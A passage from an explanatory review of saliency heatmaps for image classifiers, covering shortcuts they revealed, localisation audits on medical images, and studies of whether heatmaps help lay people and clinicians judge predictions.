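As in the test that swaps maps between networks, the fill and the patch shape should both differ from those used to make the heatmap. The choice of control matters as much, and the heatmap that the same method produced for a different photograph is a better control than scattered random pixels, which differ from most heatmaps in shape as well as content. The other photograph's heatmap is just as blurred and as likely to favour the middle of the frame, but it contains no information about the image under test. If removing the pixels it highlights lowers the prediction as fast as using the image's own heatmap, the score reflects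 the shape of the holes.

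## Heatmaps on real data: shortcuts found and lesions missed

The best argument for heatmaps is that they have helped people find shortcuts that nobody had deliberately put in the data. In the two cases below, a heatmap highlighted an odd part of the image, and the researchers then edited that part to see whether the prediction changed.

### A tag on horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across the picture. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Both recognised horses well, but on some pictures the network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap instead highlighted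 the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag like this, which was distinctive of that class.

Two image edits confirmed the suspicion. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These results come from the classifiers' outputs, so they would hold even if LRP were a poor method.

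Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also sorted them automatically with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). This method makes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups similar maps. The horse maps fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differs between the two formats. A shortcut that could appear anywhere in the picture might not form a group.

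SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the borders, and the padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane heatmaps marked the padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye.

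### Letters and shoulders on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly in such data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. On X-rays from a Spanish region, the detector lost half its predictive performance.

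The heatmaps, made with Expected Gradients, suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that label the left or right side of the body, arrows, image borders and the shoulder region. DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these possible shortcuts by editing X-rays. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, and they moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where positive images tended to have them. As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size.

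| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Odds multiplied by about | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's letters | −5.63 | 1/280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's letters | +13.85 | 1,000,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved up | +6.57 | 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's p-values, which equal $(r+1)/(n+1)$ when $r$ of $n$ random patches have a larger effect. The control is needed because pasting alone might change the score. The numbers come from single examples, so they show that the detector can use these shortcuts but not how often the shortcuts determine a diagnosis.

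It is less clear how much the heatmaps contributed. The poor results in Spain had already indicated a problem, and averaging all the X-rays from each source also shows the different letters and borders, without any classifier. The heatmaps narrowed down which differences to test. They may be more useful when a shortcut also works at the new hospital, because accuracy there would not reveal it. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient position carried over between their two datasets in this way.

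### Misses rarely reach print

Published discoveries cannot be used to estimate what share of shortcuts heatmaps reveal, because researchers publish shortcuts they have found and confirmed, and usually nobody learns of the ones they overlook. The aeroplane padding is a rare documented miss, and we know of it only because a second method found it. Researchers can count misses when they plant the shortcuts themselves, and in those tests heatmaps did poorly when people did not know what to look for.

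Papers that present a new classifier often show heatmaps in ways that make a miss even less likely to be noticed. *EpistoNet*, which introduces a COVID-19 detector, says a Grad-CAM map makes it obvious that the model focuses on lung opacities. It attributes a wrong prediction to the image's texture or to medical devices and wires in it. *ViTCNN* had one expert check a subset of its explanations for agreement with known pathology, and concludes that the model does not rely on background artefacts. *An Explainable Patch-Based Deep Learning Framework for Marker-Specific Computational Assessment* shows Grad-CAM maps for the tissue patches with the highest quality scores, and says so. This selection would hide a shortcut that mainly affects poor-quality images.

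*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* is more careful. It found that heatmaps highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, but describes these only as possible shortcuts. Determining whether the models rely on them requires editing the images, as in the letter swap.

### Scores based on an expert's outline

To count misses on real data, researchers need images where an expert has marked the object or lesion. The simplest score is the pointing game. As *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes it, a heatmap counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside any box drawn around an object of the class. The final score is the share of images with a hit.

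A hit rate means little without its chance level, which is the share of the picture that the object fills. Other localisation scores have chance levels too. Let the outline cover a share $a$ of the image, and let the thresholded map mark a share $h$:

| Score | What it measures | Value for a map unrelated to the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the peak falls inside the outline | $a$ |
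| Share of importance | How much of the map's total falls inside | $a$ |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | How well the map ranks inside pixels above outside ones | about $a$ |
| Intersection over union | Overlap of the marked area and the outline | about $ah/(a+h-ah)$ |

Some studies also measure how much of the outline the map covers, but a map that highlights the whole image scores perfectly on this measure. In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a study of CT scans of drowning victims, one network's maps covered all of the area that experts had marked, yet the intersection over union was only 0.14.

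Even these chance levels are too low a baseline if lesions tend to occur in the same places. A stricter baseline is a fixed map of where lesions usually occur, used unchanged for every patient.

### Two audits on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, made this comparison for eight heatmap methods. They trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and pneumonia. The test sets contained 246 X-rays with a pneumothorax, which experts had outlined, and 601 with pneumonia, which experts had marked with boxes. Each method faced four tests:

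- **Localisation:** does the map find the marked area better than the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data?
- **Randomisation:** does the map change enough when the network's weights are scrambled?
- **Repeatability:** do two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 give similar maps?
- **Reproducibility:** do InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 give similar maps?

No method passed all four on either dataset. These are the AUPRC scores for localisation:

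| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Network trained to find the area | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image, was the only method to beat the average outline. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did about as well as the average outline on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. For SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients, a scrambled network's maps located pneumonia better than the trained network's.

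XRAI was also the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.64 between retrained networks for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Some of its success may therefore come from regions that follow the anatomy regardless of what the network has learned. The learned weights still had some effect, since XRAI located both conditions better with trained networks than with scrambled ones.

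Guided backpropagation passed Arun and colleagues' randomisation test, although it had failed the original version on photographs. Their version required the scrambled network's map to resemble the unscrambled network's map less than two different patients' maps resemble each other. The threshold therefore depends on the method. Chest X-rays share one layout, so two patients' maps may be quite similar under a method that redraws the image, which makes the test easy to pass. The test is much harder for a noisy method, because its maps of two patients hardly resemble each other.

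Arun and colleagues set the threshold for repeatability at an SSIM of 0.5, an arbitrary value chosen as the midpoint of the scale. They also compared the maps with U-Net, a network trained to outline the pneumothorax. Two U-Nets agreed with an SSIM of 0.98, but outlines leave most of the image blank, and blank areas raise SSIM. They acknowledge that retrained classifiers need not have the same explanation. The localisation result does not depend on any of these choices, and it supports their advice to train a network for localisation if a hospital wants the location. Such a network needs outlines for training, and its output would not explain the original classifier.

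The second audit added a human benchmark. Two experts rarely draw exactly the same outline, so it is more realistic to ask whether a heatmap does as well as another radiologist than to expect perfect agreement. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues (2022) tested seven heatmap methods on ten conditions that doctors often diagnose from chest X-rays. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. The team concluded that heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Disagreement between experts can't fully explain the low scores, but the classifier might still be relying on other parts of the image.

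### Lymph-node tissue: good overlap without a chance level

More recent results can look better. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, trained three networks to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The images were small patches of tissue, 96 pixels wide. Pathologists' outlines were available for 2,847 patches with cancer. The study compared the heatmaps with these outlines and also ran removal tests, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with the image mean. The first column below is for EfficientNetB3, the most accurate network, and the second is an average over all three:

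| Method | Intersection over union with the outline | Average fall in probability during removal |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

SHAP ranked only third for agreement with a pathologist, measured by overlap, but first on the removal test, which measures effect on the network. A method can therefore do well on one measure and less well on the other, even on the same kind of images, although the removal test has its own problems with fill values.

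The study gives no chance level for the overlap, which is a serious gap because cancer can fill much of a small patch and sometimes fills all of it. If the outline covers 52% of a patch, a map that marks the entire patch scores 0.52, the same as the best method's average. The evaluation also excluded patches that the network misclassified and maps with less than 5% of pixels above the threshold. Both exclusions remove cases where a heatmap might have failed.

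Costa da Silva also concludes that better classifiers produce better-located heatmaps, citing a rank correlation of 0.81 between accuracy (measured by the area under the ROC curve) and overlap across 15 combinations of network and method. However, the averages in the paper's table give a correlation of about 0.50. Overlap did rise with accuracy for all five methods, but three networks are too few to establish a general rule.

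Patches that consist entirely of cancer are another example of the methods measuring different things. LIME gave these patches low scores everywhere, because hiding some of the tissue leaves plenty of evidence visible. Its map misses the lesion by the usual metrics, but it correctly shows that no single region was essential.

### An audit of mammograms by breast density

In the most thorough of these audits, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (November 2026), Jaheen asked whether heatmaps locate cancers less accurately in dense breasts. Dense tissue and many lesions both appear white on a mammogram, so a lesion can be hard to see against the surrounding tissue. If heatmaps are also less accurate in dense breasts, the patients whose images are hardest to read get the worst explanations.

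The study used 1,345 views with a malignant lesion, from 751 patients. Of these views, 632 showed dense breasts and 713 showed non-dense ones. Jaheen trained ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Each network had five versions, so that every view could be explained using a version that had not been trained on that patient. The networks' average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 overall, 0.755 for dense breasts and 0.820 for non-dense ones. Every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the study did not cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

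The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blurred a window 12.5 mm wide. In the pointing game, a heatmap peak within 5 mm of the lesion counted as a hit. This margin raises the chance of a random hit from 0.5% to 2% for a round lesion 1 cm across in a breast image of 159 cm², the median size in the dense group. In the non-dense group, where the median was 198 cm², the chance with the margin is 1.6% for a lesion of the same size. Jaheen therefore calculated the chance of a random hit separately for each view.

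The main score was the energy lift, which compares how much importance each pixel gets inside and outside the lesion. Leaving out a small correction that keeps the score finite, it is

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/a}{(1-E)/(1-a)}$$

where $E$ is the lesion's share of the map's positive importance and $a$ its share of the breast area. A uniform map scores 0. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 20% of the importance, each of its pixels gets about 12 times as much as a pixel elsewhere, and the energy lift is 3.6 bits. Each bit is a factor of two.

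Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in the others. Random peaks would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the difference. These are the gaps for all three methods, where a negative number means worse maps in dense breasts:

| Gap between dense and non-dense breasts | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | −14.1 | −10.4 | −12.7 |
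| Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted for case mix | −7.6 | −3.7 | −6.8 |
| Energy lift in bits, unadjusted | −0.86 | −0.62 | −1.27 |
| Energy lift, same adjustment for all methods | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.56 |
| Energy lift, separate adjustment for each method | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

Differences in case mix, meaning the kinds of lesions and images in each group, explained about half of occlusion's gap in energy lift and most or all of the gap for the other two methods. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts but 31.8% in the others. They scored 1.81 bits lower than masses, which are solid lumps. The difference in calcification share alone accounts for a gap of roughly $(0.587 - 0.318) \times 1.81 \approx 0.49$ bits. The adjustment for case mix also covered lesion size, breast size, view angle and a few other factors.

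In the main analysis, only occlusion still had a statistically significant gap, and most of it came from EfficientNet (−1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 for ResNet-50). That analysis assumed that a factor such as lesion type affects all three methods equally, but this assumption clearly failed a statistical test. With separate adjustments for each method, all three remaining gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant. There is therefore little evidence that occlusion is especially unfair to patients with dense breasts.

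Whether to adjust for lesion type depends on why it differs with tissue density. If dense tissue hides masses more than it hides calcifications, density changes which cancers radiologists find, and adjusting for lesion type removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density cannot influence, Grad-CAM still had a gap of −0.51 bits. Regardless of the adjustment, the patients received the unadjusted maps.

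### Is the image, the classifier or the heatmap method to blame?

Jaheen used three controls to look for the source of the gaps. The first is a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions are less conspicuous there. The gap was larger than this by 0.42 bits for Grad-CAM, 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and 0.83 for occlusion, though only occlusion's excess remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

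As a second control, the study scrambled all of the networks' weights. The density gap disappeared for Grad-CAM and for Integrated Gradients, which the study tried only on ResNet-50. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned. But the heatmap methods could still be causing it, because a map with no information about lesions locates them equally badly in both groups. A method that works on masses but fails on calcifications would also show a gap only with trained networks.

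The third control measures how much the classifier relies on the lesion, without using a heatmap. It fills in the lesion and its 5 mm margin from the surrounding tissue, records how far the malignancy score falls, and subtracts the average fall for up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. On the scale of the calibrated score, reliance on the lesion was 0.34 lower in dense breasts before adjustment and 0.24 lower after it. This suggests that the heatmaps marked the lesion less partly because the classifiers used it less. However, part of the difference may arise because the tissue used as filling in a dense breast is often white like the lesion, so filling in the lesion may change the image less.

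### A hit can be wrong and a miss can be right

Comparing a heatmap with an expert's outline tests the classifier and the heatmap method together:

| | Map marks the lesion | Map marks something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses the lesion** | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
| **Classifier uses something else** | Unfaithful map | Faithful map of a poor classifier |

Suppose the classifier relies on the lesion in a share $u$ of the images and on one other feature in the rest, and the map marks the right one of the two with probability $q$. The hit rate is then

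$$uq + (1-u)(1-q)$$

A hit rate of 44% could come from a classifier that uses the lesion in 44% of images and maps that are always right ($q = 1$), or from a classifier that always uses the lesion ($u = 1$) and maps that are right 44% of the time. Collecting more outlines cannot distinguish these two cases.

Misses can therefore be the most informative cases, because they may show that the classifier uses the background (*Ablation Path Saliency*, 2022). Arun and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which are used to treat pneumothorax, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. Much of the tube lies outside the outline, so a faithful map would mark it and get a low score. In the mammography audit, removal tests based on ROAD suggested that the maps were at least somewhat faithful in 94% to 99% of views, even though Grad-CAM's peaks missed about half of the lesions.

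Hits can mislead in the opposite direction. In the chest X-ray audit, the average outline located pneumonia better than seven of the eight heatmap methods, even though it contains no information about any classifier. A heatmap may also stay in the right place after the classifier has stopped working properly. Zhang, Chao and colleagues report in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* that a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve fell by 8.6% while its heatmap did not change.

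The lesion-reliance test addresses this ambiguity by measuring the classifier's use of the lesion without a heatmap. If the heatmap marks a different area, making the same edit there can show whether the classifier uses that area instead.

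## What people conclude from heatmaps, and the risk of confirmation

Most readers of a heatmap, such as a doctor looking at a scan, have no access to the classifier, so they can't edit the image and see how the score changes. They can only compare the heatmap with their own idea of what should matter. If the bright area is where they expected it, they may accept both the heatmap and the prediction without checking either.

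### Three routes to confirmation

How much a heatmap should change a reader's mind depends on how often it would look the same if the reader were wrong. Suppose a reader suspects that a classifier uses the object in the picture, and the map marks the object. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{uses it} \mid \text{marked})}{P(\text{does not} \mid \text{marked})} = \frac{P(\text{uses it})}{P(\text{does not})} \times \frac{P(\text{marked} \mid \text{uses it})}{P(\text{marked} \mid \text{does not})}$$

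A reader who started at 50% should end at 75% if the last fraction is 0.9/0.3 = 3, and stay at 50% if it is 1. Confirmation means becoming more certain even though the fraction is close to 1, which can happen in three ways.

- **The method redraws the object.** Guided backpropagation roughly copies the image, and an edge detector's output can pass for a heatmap, so the object appears whatever the classifier uses.
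- **The evaluation rewards agreement with people.** Researchers who choose the method that best matches human outlines will favour maps that mark the object when the classifier uses it, but also maps that mark it when the classifier does not.
- **The reader takes an ambiguous map as support and stops looking.** A blob over a dog's head covers the ears, the fur, the collar and some of the background. A reader who expected the ears to matter has no reason to test the rest.

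A randomisation test can expose a method whose maps reproduce the object regardless of the network, but people can still read too much into a map that does depend on the network. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how people see a map highlight an object, conclude that the network uses that object, and wrongly accept the method as correct. The paper still considers visual inspection useful for debugging.

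### Should plausibility take precedence?

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, defend agreement with people as a standard for judging heatmaps. They introduce RFEM, a heatmap method for vision transformers that filters out weak attention values, and a class-dependent version of it. They test both against records of where people looked. One set of these was recorded while people tried to identify the architectural style of Mexican buildings in 284 photographs.

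They argue that heatmaps are for people, and that a heatmap can pass a removal test without anyone being able to interpret it. They write that plausibility measures "should take precedence over alternative evaluation criteria" because these measures assess interpretability directly and still give insight into the model's decisions. They also report removal tests and stability, so they do not propose to ignore faithfulness. One could add that removal tests have serious faults too, and that a record of human gaze, unlike a removal test, does not depend on a fill value.

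But gaze gives insight into the model only if the model uses what people look at. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Suppose a classifier uses the tag when there is one and the horse otherwise. Faithful maps would match an outline of the horse in about 80% of the photographs, while maps that always outline the horse would match in all of them. Ranking the maps by plausibility would therefore favor the ones that hide the shortcut. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), which draws its examples from text classifiers, lists the use of human-annotated explanations as ground truth among its traps.

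The results of Ayyar and colleagues show how far the two standards can diverge. On the building photographs, their class-specific method scored 0.807 for agreement with gaze, where 0.5 is chance, and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, scored only 0.615. On a test that compares removing the least and the most important pixels first, the two were almost level, at 0.92 and 0.90. (AttnLRP did much worse on insertion, so the removal tests did not agree with one another either.)

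Plausibility makes more sense as a second step, after faithfulness. If two maps are equally faithful, the one people can read is better. And once there is separate evidence that a map is faithful, a poor match between the map and what people expect is a warning about the classifier.

### What lay readers learn from a heatmap

Experiments with people often don't separate over-reliance from confirmation. Over-reliance means accepting a prediction too readily, which can happen with any kind of advice. Confirmation is narrower and means accepting a particular account of what the classifier uses because the heatmap matches what the reader expected.

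Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed most predictions, including the wrong ones:

| Images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
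|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |

Participants' judgments about which predictions were correct are of very little use. If a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, about 81% of the predictions that participants accepted would be right. For an ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy, the figure would be 84%.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it is better evidence of over-reliance. Participants did not know which bird the classifier had named, so they had no specific expectation to confirm. Some participants may also simply tend to say yes, and the study had no group without explanations to compare them with, because such a group would have had nothing to judge with the class name hidden.

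In a second task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four classes side by side and chose the correct class, again without class names. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On bird photographs, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead which class the classifier had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had predicted, but almost no idea whether it was mistaken. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer can look just as tidy as one of a right answer, so this is not necessarily a fault in the maps.

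A variation on this task is more relevant to confirmation bias. When participants doing the ImageNet version also saw the photograph's true label, they did slightly worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may have led them to favour maps that located the object well. The drop was small, so this is only weak evidence.

People still preferred to have explanations. Before they would choose a model without explanations over one with them, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk uses. They rated their understanding of the method lower after seeing their own scores.

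*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included the control group that *HIVE* lacked. Its 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class. One group saw a map from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object without any information about the classifier.

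| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (searches for the pixels that most support the class) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM users did no better on ImageNet than people who saw a map unrelated to the classifier, or no map at all. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly less accurate. Overall accuracy is low because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the test images, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

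When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs to match how often each kind occurs, heatmaps looked more useful. Accepting labels above a fixed confidence level gave 80.8% accuracy, people who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%. But the object map was among the maps that beat the fixed confidence rule by 6 to 8 points, so people can benefit from a map without learning anything about the classifier, perhaps because the map draws their eyes to the object.

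This study also weakens the case for using plausibility scores to measure how useful a heatmap is to people. The overlap between a heatmap and a human-drawn box hardly predicted whether people made the right decision with that map. The highest correlation was 0.22, which explains about 5% of the variation. Kim and colleagues found correlations near zero. Neither study tested agreement between heatmaps and human gaze.

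### Tasks where heatmaps helped

The clearest benefits appear in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether people learn how a classifier behaves. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this cycle twice. Merely liking the heatmaps would not improve a participant's predictions. The study recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from 723 of them, about 30 in each group.

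There were three tasks: huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background; two families of leaves that lay people cannot easily tell apart; and two species of fox that an ImageNet network often confused. These are the shares of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
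| Map that ignores the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points on the husky task, where occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on leaves, and no method helped on foxes. By the published $\eta^2$, the type of map explained 8.9% of the variation in scores on the husky task and 4.2% on leaves. The published F-statistics imply that it explained larger shares of the differences between participants, about 22% and 11%. The $\eta^2$ values may be smaller because they also include each person's variation between rounds.

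The maps that ignored the classifier did not help, so the gains on the first two tasks probably came from information about the classifier. This is good evidence that people can learn something true from heatmaps. However, the results don't measure confirmation, and the husky task resembles the planted shortcuts on which heatmaps do best, because seeing the snow is enough to suggest the rule.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on foxes because they show where to look but not which features matter there. If a map marks the ears of both species, the reader still does not know whether to compare their shape, size or colour. Their finding that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation, but they tested only three tasks, and other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern. Scores on a deletion test, which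 measures faithfulness, did not predict which maps would help.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians would recognize a faulty model from a strange heatmap. Clinicians might be better placed to do this than people judging birds online, because they know far more about their images. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

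A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations visibly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

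This result is about over-reliance, and it goes against a simple account of confirmation. If clinicians accepted advice because the heatmap looked plausible, these implausible heatmaps should have made them less likely to accept it. Perhaps they did not look closely, or did not realise that a bright area over the bones meant the model was using the bones.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, separated the effect of the heatmap from that of the prediction. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles, with an AI that was right on ten of each person's twelve images. The table shows how far accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with working alone:

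| Shown to participants | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Plus Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Plus a language model's written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Grad-CAM changed both figures by less than one point. The wrong prediction itself caused nearly all the harm, and only the written explanation significantly increased that harm.

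The same study tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to expertise. Medical students deferred to the AI somewhat more than physicians did on these photographs, which is better evidence for that explanation.

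### When visual explanations helped clinicians

Doctors can also make mistakes by ignoring correct AI advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. Participants rejected correct advice less often when they saw annotations, especially in difficult cases with a bleed.

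*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If 70% of readers would diagnose a scan correctly alone, about 81% would do so with this advice. This estimate includes the benefit of the prediction as well as any benefit from the annotations, and it leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong.

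An annotation on a brain scan can help by showing the reader where to check for blood, even if the classifier reached its answer for some other reason. The study therefore gives good reason to mark suspected findings, but it is weak evidence that doctors can use heatmaps to judge how a model works.

Two melanoma studies tested explanations designed to resemble those of dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians had more trust in the system and more confidence in their diagnoses than with a conventional AI, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013), and the gain did not depend on their experience. Such explanations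 can therefore help with diagnosis, but the first study's rise in trust without a clear rise in accuracy is a reason for caution. An explanation built to match what clinicians think will seem convincing even when the model has based its prediction on something else.

None of these clinical studies measures confirmation in the narrow sense. To measure it, researchers would have to keep the image and the prediction the same, vary whether the map matches the reader's expectation, and ask readers what the classifier used. The nearest evidence comes from the data scientists who chose between conflicting explanations by intuition, and from the 65 students who found maps from less accurate networks easier to understand. Both findings show that people like plausible maps, but not how often this preference leads them to a false belief about a model.

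### Knowing where without knowing why

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that heatmaps leave the reader to work out which feature in the marked area the model used, which is the most important step. If a map marks part of a lung, the model may have used a shadow that indicates pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a texture that no doctor would notice. Clinicians have to guess, and they tend to assume that the model used what they would have used. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rather rely on thorough validation of a model's performance than on explanations of single predictions.

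The fox experiment supports them, but location alone is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. Nothing in the corner of a horse photograph can be legitimate evidence of a horse, so a map that marks the corner is a reason to suspect the classifier, whatever it has picked up there. The argument that location is not enough is strongest when the map marks the right organ, which is also when readers are most likely to be satisfied with the map.

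Validation at a new hospital misses shortcuts that also work there, and a heatmap may reveal them. But in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps that pointed to the wrong place did not help, so this argument for heatmaps applies better to auditors who have time to investigate than to doctors with a patient waiting.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argue more broadly that researchers rely too much on intuition and striking pictures, and should state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. The claim "the model focuses on the lungs" is hard to refute if any warm colour near the lungs counts in its favour. An experiment could more easily refute the claim that covering the lungs lowers the score more than covering an equal area elsewhere.

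Vague readings of heatmaps do little harm as a source of ideas, but they do harm when a paper presents them as findings. A rule against them might have prevented the discovery of the horse tag, which began as an impression. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested that impression by pasting the tag onto a car, and it would have failed the test if the classifier had still answered "car".

### Safeguards for readers

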